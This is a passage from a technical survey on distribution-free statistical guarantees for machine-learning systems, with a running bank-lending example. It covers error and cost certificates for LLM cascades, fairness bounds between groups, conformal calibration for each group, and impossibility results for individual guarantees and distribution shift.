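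If each of K models has a miss rate of at most α, the cascade accepts a wrong answer with probability at most Kα, because an accepted answer can be wrong only if the prediction set of the model that gave it omitted the correct answer. A bank with two models and a 5% limit would have to calibrate each at 2.5%. Dou and colleagues show that the limit improves to α if each model's sets contain the correct answer as often on the queries it settles as they do overall, but exchangeability doesn't imply this. The limit doesn't cover errors made when even the last model fails to settle on one answer and the cascade returns the most frequent one.

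For two models, the average cost per query is c₁ + c₂ × (share of queries passed on). With c₁ = 1 for the small model, c₂ = 2.7 for the larger one and 20% of queries passed on, this is 1.54, or 43% less than sending everything to the larger model. But at these costs, if the small model answers fewer than 37% of queries without passing them on, the cascade costs more than using the larger model alone, and the method has no rule to prevent this.

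*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the error limit among the models. If a model accepts 10 queries out of 100 and gets two wrong, its own error rate is 20%, but it adds only two percentage points to the error rate of the whole system. These contributions add up exactly to the system's error rate, so an engineer can give each model a share of the limit and check each on separate data. The cascade goes into use only if every model passes. Separate checks show which model is responsible for a failure, but they split the labelled data into many parts. The main comparison used an overall error limit of 45%, which few users would accept. At that limit, the method cut cost by 30% relative to a single system-wide check on one of three benchmarks.

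### Costs with no maximum

The rule in *CodeRescue* requires a known maximum cost, and a loose maximum makes it useless. The rule adds an imaginary worst case to the sample. With 360 calibration tasks and a maximum of $1, this adds 0.28 cents to the average, more than the 0.26 cents the router spent per task at the budget described above. A reasoning model with no limit on output length has no maximum cost.

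In 1956 Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved that no useful distribution-free upper limit exists for the mean in that case. The bank faced the same obstacle with unlimited loan losses. Li and Long give a short proof, which takes any distribution of costs and changes it so that the cost is some enormous number M with a tiny probability ε. A sample of n queries contains this cost with probability at most nε, so nearly all samples are unchanged. But the true mean is now at least εM, which grows without limit as M increases. A valid upper limit must exceed this mean with probability at least 1 − δ, even though the change rarely shows up in the sample. The limit must therefore be infinite with probability at least 1 − δ, even on data from the original distribution.

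Two related quantities have valid limits because each lies within a known range. They are the clipped mean, which counts every cost above a threshold as equal to the threshold, and the probability that the cost exceeds the threshold. Li and Long bound both for a series of thresholds, each double the last, so that the user can pick one after seeing the data. They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, with nine samples per problem. From 659 problems, they could certify that, at a threshold of 4,096 tokens, the clipped mean was at most about 2,800 tokens and at most 5.4% of problems cost more than the threshold. (A token is a short piece of text, and providers usually charge by the token.) These bounds still don't limit the average cost, since one query in a million could cost any amount.

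An operator can also cap the running cost of each answer by cutting the model off after a set number of tokens. The mean cost then has a valid limit. Answers ruined by the cut-off count towards the error rate, which the operator can bound by the usual methods.

### Certificates for test-time scaling

An engineer tuning a language model usually looks at results as they arrive, tries new prompts and stops when the numbers seem good enough, rather than fixing a list of settings and a sample size beforehand. Li and Long prove a limit that remains valid when she works this way. It is anytime-valid, meaning that it holds at every sample size at once, so she can stop whenever she likes.

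She has to make one commitment before seeing any calibration data. She assigns each recipe a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. These weights form the prior P. She may later deploy a single recipe or a random mixture of recipes, which we write as Q. Let L(Q) be the true error rate of Q and L̂ₙ(Q) its error rate on the first n problems. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every n and every Q at once,

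kl(L̂ₙ(Q) ‖ L(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n · n(n + 1)/δ)] / n.

The left side, kl(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)), measures how far apart two error rates a and b are, and is zero when they are equal. On the right, KL(Q‖P) accounts for choosing a recipe after seeing the data. For a single recipe it equals ln(1/P), where P is that recipe's weight, so with M equally weighted recipes it is ln M. The other term accounts for chance variation in the sample and for the freedom to stop at any time.

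The proof starts with one recipe and one sample size n, for which the average of exp(n·kl) over possible samples is at most 2√n, whatever the recipe's true error rate. The same limit therefore holds when exp(n·kl) is also averaged over all recipes with the prior's weights. By Markov's inequality, the weighted average on any one sample is rarely much larger than 2√n. A standard inequality extends the result from the prior to every Q at once and adds a term KL(Q‖P) to the bound. Li and Long assign a failure probability of δ/(n(n + 1)) to each sample size n, and these probabilities add up to δ.

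In the main test, the engineer could choose among 1, 3, 5 and 9 samples per problem from gpt-4.1-mini. The selected recipe used five samples and made 26 errors on 659 calibration problems from GSM8K, or 3.9%. Choosing among four recipes adds a term of ln 4, or 1.4, and the other term is 19.9 for δ at 5%. Their sum divided by 659 is 0.032, and the largest true error rate within that distance of 3.9% is 10.9%. On the other half of the problems, the recipe's error rate was also 3.9%.

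The certificate is valid but loose. In 12,000 random splits across four sets of recipes, it never fell below the error rate on the remaining problems, although the guarantee allows this 5% of the time. Most of the gap comes from the simple formula for optional stopping. Choosing among recipes adds little, since the 1.4 is small compared with the 19.9. Li and Long report that an existing method, which combines a sharper limit for each recipe with a Bonferroni-style correction, gives 6.7% on the same data and also allows optional stopping. That method is the better choice for a short list of recipes. The new theorem is more useful when the possible recipes form a continuous range or when the engineer wants to deploy a mixture.

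Searching more recipes requires only slightly more labelled problems. To certify that a recipe with a true error rate of 2% meets a 4% limit, the engineer needs about 4,100 problems when choosing among four recipes and about 4,400 when choosing among 24. She can give half of the total weight to a trusted family of recipes. In one experiment, the certificate for the best recipe in such a family stayed at 19.9% as the number of alternatives grew to more than 2,700. With equal weights, it rose from 20.3% to 21.2%.

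Li and Long prove that when M equally good recipes make independent errors and M is very large, any valid limit for the apparent winner must include a penalty close to ln M for choosing among them. The engineer also can't choose the prior after seeing the calibration questions, even without their answers, because she could then put all the weight on a recipe that works on those questions and fails on all others.

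To limit error and cost together, the engineer applies the theorem once to errors and once to tokens, measured as a share of a known maximum, and divides δ between the two. The earlier test with two limits didn't need this division because the bank had fixed both limits in advance and only asked whether a setting met them. Here the data determine two upper bounds, and either could be wrong. In return, the engineer can see the results before deciding how many tokens a gain in accuracy is worth. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, taking 17 samples per problem gave an error rate of 7.3% on held-out problems and used 4,338 calibration tokens on average. Stopping once the leading answer was three votes ahead, with at most nine samples, gave the same held-out error rate and used 909 tokens. The certified upper bounds on error were 14.4% and 15.2%, respectively.

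### Why agreement among samples cannot replace labels

Li and Long prove that agreement among a model's answers can't, in general, replace expensive labels for certifying accuracy. Voting selects the model's most common answer whether or not it is correct, so a model can give the same answer nine times out of nine and still be wrong.

Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 40% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer the other 60%. A majority vote among nine samples is right about 27% of the time, and a vote among 65 samples only about 5%. More computation makes the system more consistent but less accurate on this problem. If the percentages were reversed, the vote among 65 samples would almost always be right, and nobody could distinguish the two cases from the samples alone.

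Li and Long also counted votes on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder mathematics problems. A wrong answer got more votes than the correct one on 28.4% of problems with gpt-4.1-mini and 27.2% with Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, this happened on 6.6% of all problems even though at least one of the nine samples was correct. Much stronger models now exist, so these percentages don't describe current systems, but the theorem applies to any model. An operator can therefore certify a cascade's running cost from unlabelled queries, but needs labelled ones to certify its error rate.

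### When the router uses the calibrated threshold

A bank may want the error limit to hold separately for applications that the cheap model settles and for those that need a second opinion. The guarantee can fail within these groups if the calibrated threshold also determines which cases belong to them. Baghi (2026), in *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition*, gives an extreme example. Suppose conformal scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the calibrated threshold is about 0.9. The system sends every case with a score above the threshold to a second group, then uses the same scores and threshold to build prediction sets there. Every set in that group therefore leaves out the true answer. Coverage is about 90% overall but zero in the second group. A guarantee for each group would have been possible if the groups had been fixed before calibration.

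On a collection of video clips labelled for sentiment, reusing the threshold lowered overall coverage only from 90.1% to 88.8%, although in a synthetic test coverage fell to 45%. Baghi therefore doesn't conclude that all such routing is unsafe. The Kα limit in *Conformal Cascade* still holds in the example because it counts errors over all queries, but it is weak for the queries that reach a later model. If one query in ten reaches the second model, and that model's sets miss the truth on 5% of all queries, they could miss it on half of the queries the model receives.

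One remedy is to route without using any calibrated number. Another is to list complete policies in advance, with rules for when each stops and answers, and to apply *Learn then Test* to each policy in each group. The bank can then choose a policy using the same data, provided it declines to answer in any group where that policy failed the test. With a 10% error limit and δ at 10%, even a single test needs at least 22 answered cases from the group without an error, and testing many policies and groups together raises that minimum.

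Baghi tried the second remedy on heart recordings. The system starts with one electrical signal and may move on to two and then eight, at rising cost. It gave an answer for 71.2% of 1,904 held-out patients and disagreed with the cardiologist's diagnosis on 7.4% of those, at about half the cost of using every signal for everyone. The 10% error limit applied separately to each stage at which a patient could receive an answer, but not to each diagnosis. Among the heart attack patients who received an answer, about 34% received a wrong one.

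## Can gaps between groups be bounded, and can a guarantee reach each person?

Baghi's system for reading heart recordings was far less accurate for patients with heart attacks than for patients as a whole. To guard against such a gap, the bank can prove a limit on the difference in error between groups or a separate limit on each group's error. Either way, it needs labelled files from every group, and the size of the smallest group usually limits how much it can prove.

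### Two definitions of equal treatment

Demographic parity requires a model to approve the same share of every group. In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure departures from it by the absolute difference between two groups' approval rates, which the bank limits to ε. Equalized odds compares only people with the same outcome. Among applicants who would repay, the model must decline the same share of each group, and among those who would default, it must approve the same share of each group.

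A useful model can't satisfy both equalized odds and equal approval rates if the groups repay at different rates. Suppose 95% of group 1 and 85% of group 2 would repay, and the model approves 90% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in each group. It satisfies equalized odds, but it approves 87% of group 1 and 81% of group 2. This 6-point gap is the 10-point difference in repayment rates multiplied by 0.6, the difference between the approval rates for repayers and defaulters, so it would disappear only if the model approved repayers and defaulters equally often. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai et al., 2026) cites a related theorem that when groups have different underlying rates, no method can satisfy both definitions and also produce scores that match the observed frequencies in each group. The bank therefore has to decide which gap matters before it can prove anything about it.

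### One interval per group

The bank can bound the gap between two groups by computing a confidence interval for each group's rate and taking the largest difference the intervals allow. If the intervals are [L₁, U₁] and [L₂, U₂], the true gap is at most the larger of U₁ − L₂ and U₂ − L₁. *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications* (Deng, Zollo and colleagues, 2023) uses this rule for differences in many measures of loss, including medians.

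With two groups and two-sided Hoeffding intervals, the margin for a group of n files is √(ln(4/δ) / 2n). Suppose the bank has 2,000 files from one group and 100 from the other, δ is 5%, and the model approves 80% of each. The margins are 0.033 and 0.148, so the bank can prove only that the gap is at most 0.18, although the observed gap is zero. Adding 100 files from the smaller group would reduce this bound to 0.14, while adding a million from the larger group would reduce it only to about 0.15. Exact binomial intervals are tighter but still give about 0.13 from the original files. To prove a limit of 0.05 with Hoeffding intervals, the bank would need about 3,500 files from each group even if it observed no gap.

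Equalized odds requires more data, because the bank has to estimate two rates in each group. If only ten of the 100 people in the smaller group would default, the margin on their approval rate is 0.50, which rules out very little.

Suppose the bank skips the margins and trains a model whose gap is within the limit on the training data. Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2022), in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees*, prove that, under standard conditions, the model's true gap exceeds the limit about half the time in large samples. If a smaller gap reduces accuracy, training pushes the measured gap up to the limit, and the true gap is then about as likely to be above the limit as below it. They confirmed this with a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, limiting the gap between men and women. Adding a margin raised the chance of meeting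 the limit to about 95% and increased the error rate by about 2%. Their guarantee is asymptotic, so it can be inaccurate for small groups.

### Seldonian algorithms

In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues build the safety margin into training. They call their algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The procedure has four steps:

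1. The user defines the undesirable behaviour as a quantity g that must not exceed zero, such as the approval gap minus 0.05, and chooses δ.
2. The algorithm splits the data D into two parts, D₁ and D₂.
3. Using D₁, it selects a candidate model that should perform well and is also likely to pass the test in the next step.
4. Using D₂, it computes an upper limit on the candidate's g. If the limit is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

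If a(D) is the algorithm's output, the guarantee is Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, where "no solution found" counts as safe. The proof needs only one valid test because D₂ isn't used to choose the candidate. Step 3 has to allow for the margin in step 4, because a candidate that only just meets the limit on D₁ would nearly always fail step 4. As with any search over many settings, the user can't keep testing new candidates on the same D₂ until one passes.

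Thomas and colleagues tested the method on records of 43,303 students in Brazil, predicting each student's average grade over the first three semesters of university from nine entrance exam scores. On average, linear regression, a neural network and a random forest all predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The two average errors differed by about 0.3 points on a four-point scale, according to UMass' *AI Safety*, a website about the research. Two Seldonian versions of regression kept this difference within the limit of 0.05, with δ at 5%, and never returned "no solution found". Unlike demographic parity, this limit allows higher predictions for a group that earns higher grades.

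In a second test, the algorithms predicted whether a student's grade average would exceed 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. Only the Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five. Two existing methods for training fair models, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each broke at least one limit.

The results on grades have no finite-sample proof. Both versions of regression were what Thomas and colleagues call quasi-Seldonian, meaning they rely on reasonable but false assumptions, such as that an average follows a bell curve exactly. Hoeffding's inequality would avoid that assumption but give a wide margin. If half the students had been used for the safety test, split evenly between men and women, and errors could range from −4 to 4, the margin on the difference between the groups would have been about 0.23, more than four times the limit. A bound that adapts to how much the errors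 vary, such as the betting method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, would probably give a much narrower margin.

Luo and colleagues extend the approach to a company that supplies processed data to others. The company converts each person's record into a list of numbers, called a representation, and wants to limit the approval gap of every model later built on it. The algorithm trains an adversary to predict each person's group from the representation, because a model that succeeds has the largest possible gap. It then uses separate data to bound the adversary's gap. The proof requires the best possible adversary, but in practice Luo and colleagues train an approximate one, so a customer's model that separates the groups better than that adversary could exceed the limit.

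### Gaps between prediction sets

*A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) adapts fairness criteria to systems that output prediction sets by replacing "the model predicts this answer" with "the set contains this answer". Demographic parity then compares how often each group's sets contain a favourable answer, such as "repay".

Their algorithm starts from the ordinary conformal threshold and tries higher ones. For each threshold, it computes the share of calibration cases in each group whose set contains the favourable answer, adds a small allowance for each group's size, and finds the largest gap. It chooses the lowest threshold that brings this gap within the limit. Raising the threshold only adds answers to the sets, so overall coverage doesn't fall. Everybody gets the same threshold, so the bank doesn't need to know an applicant's group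 when it makes a decision.

Vadlamani and colleagues tested the framework on US census data, using a model that sorted people into four income classes and comparing nine racial groups. They applied the four-fifths rule, used by many regulators, which requires one group's selection rate to be at least 80% of another's. With ordinary conformal prediction, the lowest ratio was between 0.36 and 0.40, depending on the score. The framework raised it to between 0.79 and 0.80, while the average set grew from about 2.2 answers to about 2.7. A high enough threshold would close any gap by putting every answer in every set, so a small gap is a good result only if the sets are also small.

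The allowance for group size is 1/(n + 1), or about 0.01 for a group of 100, whereas the Hoeffding margin was 0.148. This allowance is correct only on average over calibration samples. It doesn't cover the error in a single sample of 100 files, where the observed share has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. A bank that wants a limit on the gap of the one system it deploys should therefore use confidence intervals. On a social network dataset with about 2,200 calibration cases, Vadlamani and colleagues defined groups by region and gender together, which left at most a few hundred cases for each combination of group and label. The measured gap was slightly above the 0.1 limit.

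### Measuring inequality without groups

A bank that does not record its applicants' race or religion can still limit how unevenly losses fall on individuals, using measures that economists developed for income. One such measure is the Gini coefficient, E|X − X′| / (2E[X]), where X and X′ are the losses of two people picked at random. If everyone has a loss of 0.2, the coefficient is 0. If a fifth of people have a loss of 1 and the rest have none, the average is still 0.2 but the coefficient is 0.8.

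Deng and colleagues bound such measures by computing a band that contains the whole distribution of losses with probability 1 − δ. They then divide the highest numerator the band allows by the lowest denominator. The band also bounds the Atkinson index, which users can adjust to give more weight to one end of the distribution.

How the band is computed matters a lot in small samples. In a test on detecting toxic comments, Deng and colleagues bounded the largest difference in median loss between four groups defined by race and gender, with 100 comments from each. The observed difference was 0.00004. The bound was 0.91 with a standard band (the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality), 0.075 with a sharper one and 0.016 with a band optimized for the purpose.

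When each loss is 0 or 1, the Gini coefficient equals one minus the error rate, so it adds no information. It is more useful when losses vary in degree. Making well-served customers worse off also lowers the coefficient, so Deng and colleagues combine it with the average loss when they select a model.

### Calibrating each group separately

If the bank cares most about protecting the worst-served group, it can guarantee a level of coverage for each group instead of limiting the gap. Mondrian calibration, named after the painter's grids of rectangles, divides the calibration files into groups and runs split conformal prediction on each. Every group gets its own threshold and its own average guarantee:

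Pr(Y ∈ C(X) | group g) ≥ 1 − α.

A group that the model predicts poorly gets a looser threshold, so more of its applications go to the officer. Nine files from a group are enough for an informative prediction set at 90% coverage, but true coverage varies so much between small samples that it may differ by several percentage points between two groups with the same guarantee.

Finer groups quickly leave too few files in each group. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 groups, so a bank with 1,000 files has fewer than one file per group on average. Nearly all the prediction sets would then be {repay, default}.

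### Why a guarantee cannot reach every applicant

The most specific guarantee would hold among people with exactly the applicant's features. For the bank, this means Pr(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 90% for every application x, whatever the distribution of the data. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) recounts a 2005 proof by Vovk and his co-authors that only uninformative sets can satisfy this if the features vary continuously. Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman gave a version for numerical predictions in 2014.

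The proof resembles the one for costs with no maximum. Suppose a small region around an application x contains only a tiny share ε of applicants, and the distribution is changed so that everyone in that region defaults. A sample of n files includes nobody from the region with probability at least 1 − nε, so the bank almost always computes the same set for x under both distributions. The guarantee must also hold for the changed distribution, so the set for x must contain "default" at least 90% of the time. The same argument applies to "repay". Since each answer can be missing at most 10% of the time, the set must contain both at least 80% of the time, and the bank would have to refer at least 80% of its applications, however good the model is. If the model predicts a number, such as the size of a loss, the same reasoning shows that the set's average length must be infinite.

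The theorem would no longer apply if incomes were rounded to the nearest dollar, because two applications could then be identical. But the bank would still need at least nine earlier applications identical to the new one. A bank that uses a few coarse features can collect that many, and Mondrian calibration then gives a guarantee for each combination of feature values.

A model with accurate probabilities may well be right 90% of the time for every kind of applicant. The theorem shows only that the bank can't prove this from a sample without assuming something about how outcomes vary between similar applicants.

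### Guarantees between the group and the individual

In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), Barber, Candès and colleagues looked for weaker targets that would still address the concern about individuals. One is to require 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 5% of applicants, including groups that nobody has listed. The bank could achieve this by aiming for an overall miss rate of 0.5%. Even if all the misses fell on one such group, its miss rate would be at most 0.5/5, or 10%. The sets would be large, though, and Barber and colleagues found that a distribution-free method can do little better.

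A guarantee can also target coverage for people similar to one chosen applicant. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) gives more weight to calibration files similar to hers and guarantees coverage on average over a neighbourhood around her. A smaller neighbourhood brings the guarantee closer to her own case but leaves fewer relevant files. The bank also has to recompute the prediction set for each chosen applicant, and each guarantee applies only to that applicant's neighbourhood.

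Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès let the user choose what the guarantee should cover. In *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023), the user specifies a class of functions f of the applicant's features, and the method ensures that

E[f(X) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0 for every f in the class,

where 1{Y ∈ C(X)} is 1 if the set contains the true outcome and 0 otherwise. If f is 1 for everyone, this is ordinary coverage. If f is 1 for self-employed applicants and 0 for others, it is coverage for the self-employed. The method lets the threshold vary with the applicant's features. For example, it might add one amount for the self-employed and another for people under 30. It fits these amounts with a loss function whose minimum places 90% of the conformal scores below the threshold.

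The bank gets coverage for the self-employed and for the young without dividing its files into four groups. It gets no guarantee for young self-employed people unless it adds a function for them. The equation also ensures coverage if the mix of applicants changes in proportion to one of the chosen functions, as long as that function is never negative. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) argues that users rarely know in advance which functions to choose, and that the stronger guarantee can make the sets too large to be useful.

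A high-probability guarantee for overlapping groups needs much more data. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025), by Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, gives a bound on the error in a group's coverage that grows with the number of groups and is inversely proportional to the group's share of the population. For a group that makes up 5% of applicants, with 1,000 files, 90% coverage and δ at 10%, one term of the bound is already about 1.5. Coverage can't be wrong by more than 1, so the bound is vacuous. With 100,000 files, that term would be about 0.15.

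### What group guarantees cost a language model

Groups matter even to a user who cares only about the overall error rate, because the mix of groups may change after calibration. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested this on three small open-weight models that answered school science questions and could abstain when unsure. The limit was a 10% error rate among the questions answered, with δ at 5%.

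The calibration data contained easy, medium and hard questions in equal numbers, but half the test questions were hard and only 17% were easy. With one threshold for all questions, Qwen3-4B exceeded the 10% error limit in 47% of trials. Its average error rate was 9.9%, so violations were typically small. With a separate threshold for each difficulty level, it stayed within the limit in every trial. If the error rate is below 10% at each level, it is below 10% for any mix of levels.

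Salem and colleagues had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which could have exaggerated the effect because the threshold uses the same measure. When they used another model's confidence to define difficulty, the violation rate was still 31% with one threshold and 2% with separate thresholds.

Each separate threshold has its own chance of failure. To make all the limits hold at once, Salem and colleagues arrange the groups in a hierarchy, with all questions at the top, subjects below and levels of difficulty at the bottom, and apply a Bonferroni correction across it. The system applies the threshold for the most specific group first. If that group has too little data for a guarantee, or its threshold rejects the question, the system moves to the broader group above it.

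The table compares the violation rates under the changed mix with the share of questions answered when the mix stayed the same.

| Model | Over the limit, one threshold | Over the limit, threshold per difficulty level | Answered, one threshold | Answered, hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% | 85% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 11% | 29% | 8% |

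The simple thresholds had already stopped the violations for Qwen and Llama, so the hierarchy mainly adds the joint guarantee and a fallback for small groups. It seems too cautious here. Qwen's error rate fell to 1.8%, far below the 10% allowed, and removing the Bonferroni correction let it answer 58% of questions without violations. The version in the table also lacks a complete finite-sample proof, because it uses the same data to decide which questions reach each group's threshold and to calibrate that threshold. A version that splits the data has the proof, but it answered up to 5.5 percentage points fewer questions in a separate comparison.

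A single threshold also exceeded the limit in 11% of Qwen's trials when the mix had not changed, although δ was 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration sample, but the exact binomial limit is valid at any sample size. A likelier explanation is that they chose the most permissive of 100 thresholds without correcting for the search, or that chance differences between test samples added to the count.

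### Disparities inside a group

A guarantee for each group still allows large differences within that group. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts people's occupations from short biographies. They calibrated the prediction sets to 90% coverage for men and women separately, but within one occupation, coverage for the two sexes differed by 16.1 percentage points.

Calibrating every combination of sex and occupation separately would leave too few cases in many of them. Gao and colleagues instead propose Tilted Mondrian, which adjusts the conformal scores before calibration. The method uses a separate part of the data to find which sex has higher coverage in each occupation. Within that occupation, it raises the scores of the sex with higher coverage, which makes its prediction sets smaller, and lowers the scores of the other sex. It then calibrates men and women separately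 on fresh data, so both keep their 90% guarantee.

The worst gap fell from 16.1 to 9.0 points, and the average set grew by only about 0.01 answers. No combination that started with the higher coverage lost more than one point. These are measurements, and the method doesn't guarantee a limit on the gap within an occupation. On a dataset of how people spend their time, the worst gap rose from 1.0 to 1.3 points.

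Gao and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such adjustment can achieve. A group's coverage is the average of its coverage across occupations, so if that average is fixed, a gain in one occupation requires a loss in another. Suppose women have lower coverage than men among surgeons, who make up 20% of the women in the data, and higher coverage than men in occupations that make up another 20%. If no combination of group and occupation may lose more than one point, women can gain at most one point among surgeons and men can lose at most one, so the gap can shrink by no more than two points. If surgeons made up only 2% of the women, the same one-point loss in the other occupations could raise female surgeons' coverage by up to ten points.

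### When equal coverage leads to unequal decisions

Prediction sets often go to a person who makes the final decision, and equal coverage doesn't ensure that the sets are equally helpful to each group. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues ran experiments in which giving people these sets led to disparate impact, meaning that their decisions affected groups unequally. The disparity was larger when the sets had equal coverage for each group than when they were calibrated only for the whole population.

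A plausible explanation is that equal coverage requires larger sets for a group if the model predicts that group less accurately. The bank's officer might receive {repay} for most applicants in one group and {repay, default}, which rules out neither outcome, for most in the other. Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend equalizing set sizes rather than coverage, which they found led to less disparate impact.

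If two groups have sets of the same size, the sets will omit the true answer more often for the group that is harder to predict. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the person uses the set. An officer can recover from an omission only if they treat the set as a hint and consider answers outside it.

Gao and colleagues, who include Cresswell, point out that average set sizes can also mislead. Suppose women's sets are smaller than men's in every occupation, with 1.1 answers against 1.2 in an easy occupation and 3.0 against 3.2 in a hard one. If 80% of the women and 20% of the men work in the hard occupation, women's sets average 2.6 answers and men's 1.6. A bank that equalized these averages would shrink women's sets, which are already smaller in each occupation. Gao and colleagues suggest reweighting the groups so that they contain similar cases before comparing them. In the biography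 data, the overall difference and the difference within an occupation pointed in opposite directions in 20 comparisons before reweighting and in 2 after.

McConvey and colleagues found a similar problem with adjustments that aim at fairness metrics directly. They used 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario to test six ways of correcting a system that flags students at risk of dropping out. The corrections often made the metrics more equal but left some groups with as many errors as before, or more. Two of the corrections used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged, and so favoured groups that were already better off.

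In the bank's case, unequal set sizes appear as unequal referral rates. The bank can bound that gap by computing an interval for each group's referral rate from recent applications whose outcomes it doesn't yet know.

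## Can anything be guaranteed when the test data may differ in any way?

The guarantees so far assume that P and Q are the same. Suppose interest rates have risen and the bank no longer believes this. It has 1,000 old files with known outcomes and as many recent applications as it wants, but it will take years to learn which of the recent applicants repay. If the bank assumes nothing about how P and Q are related, it can still prove limits on running cost and on the gap in approval rates, but not a useful limit on error.

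### Two worlds with the same data

Two worlds can have the same distribution of old files and the same distribution of recent applications, and differ only in the recent applicants' outcomes, which the bank hasn't seen. In the stable world, people with given incomes and debts repay as often as they used to. In the coin-toss world, every recent applicant repays with probability one half, whatever the application contains. Anything the bank computes from its data, such as a value of λ or a prediction set, has the same distribution in both worlds. Collecting more applications doesn't help, since they are equally likely in either world.

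A guarantee that assumes nothing about the shift has to hold in both worlds. The bank doesn't know which world it is in, so its prediction sets always have to be large enough for the coin-toss world, even though smaller ones would be enough in the stable world.

Doula (2026), in *Conformal Calibration Transfer*, calculates how large the prediction sets must be. Suppose there are K possible answers and each is equally likely in deployment, whatever the input. A set of m answers then contains the true one with probability m/K, so coverage equals the average set size divided by K. Coverage of 1 − α therefore requires an average size of at least (1 − α)K. With ten possible answers and α at 10%, the sets must contain at least nine answers on average.

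Doula states this as a worst-case result, meaning that a valid procedure must produce sets this large for at least one distribution. If P may be unrelated to Q, the two-worlds argument extends the result to every distribution. The average set size depends only on the old files and the new inputs, so it is the same in the stable and coin-toss worlds. The bank therefore has to use near-vacuous sets even if its borrowers haven't changed.

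The bank has two possible answers, so a 5% limit on the miss rate requires an average of at least 1.9 answers per set. At most 10% of applications can then receive a single answer, and at least 90% go to the officer. The average application costs at least $27.10, as it did for the model that assigned its scores at random. The bound cannot be improved, because a procedure that ignores the application and picks its sets at random meets it exactly. With α at 10%, that procedure has 90% coverage under any shift and averages 1.8 answers per set.

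A less extreme pair of worlds is enough to make the sets larger than they need to be. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, consider a problem like the bank's, in which coverage has to hold separately for each true answer. Suppose that in one world only applicants with heavy debts default, and the model rates them as risky. In the other world, some applicants with light debts, whom the model rates as safe, default too. To cover defaulters in both worlds, the bank has to include "default" in many sets for people with light debts, which is unnecessary in the first world. Han and colleagues prove that any method that achieves this coverage without deployment labels, even a randomized one, produces sets that exceed the smallest valid size in the first world by a fixed amount. Unlimited unlabelled data don't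 reduce this amount.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

A bank that can't prove a limit might instead estimate its model's accuracy under Q. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows that this also requires an assumption. Even if the bank knew P and the distribution of new inputs exactly, it could determine an arbitrary model's accuracy under Q only if that knowledge and its assumptions about the shift also determined how outcomes depend on inputs under Q. A bank that knew this relation could build the best possible model, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding that model.

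Two common assumptions can give different answers from the same data. Suppose the bank's model declines applicants with high debt and approves everybody else. Of the 1,000 applicants in the old files, 200 have high debt, and half of those default. Of the 800 with low debt, 100 default. The model declines 100 people who would have repaid and approves 100 who default, so its error rate is 20%. The share of applicants with high debt then rises from 20% to 35%.

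Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the probability of each outcome for a given input stays the same. The model still errs on 50% of applicants with high debt and 12.5% of the others, so its error rate rises to about 26%. Under label shift, the frequencies of outcomes change, but the distribution of inputs within each outcome stays the same. In the old files, half of the defaulters and 12.5% of the repayers had high debt. For 35% of all applicants to have high debt, the default rate must have risen from 20% to 60%. The model approves half of the defaulters and declines 12.5% of the repayers, which gives an error rate of 35%.

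The applications don't show which figure is correct. Garg and colleagues prove that a method that estimates accuracy correctly under one of these assumptions must be wrong in some cases under the other. The bank has to use what it knows about the economy to decide whether higher debts are causing more defaults or more people who were going to default are now applying.

### When the relation of outcome to input stays the same

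Covariate shift excludes the coin-toss world, and it is often a plausible assumption. It still isn't enough for a guarantee.

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, study how to train a model for Q with labelled data from P and unlabelled data from Q. They examine three assumptions: that the two input distributions are similar, that some model in the chosen class has low error on both P and Q, and that covariate shift holds. If either of the first two fails, the other two don't ensure that any algorithm will succeed. For example, suppose the bank's old files all come from salaried employees and the new applications all come from the self-employed. The relation between features and repayment may be unchanged, but the bank has never observed it among the self-employed.

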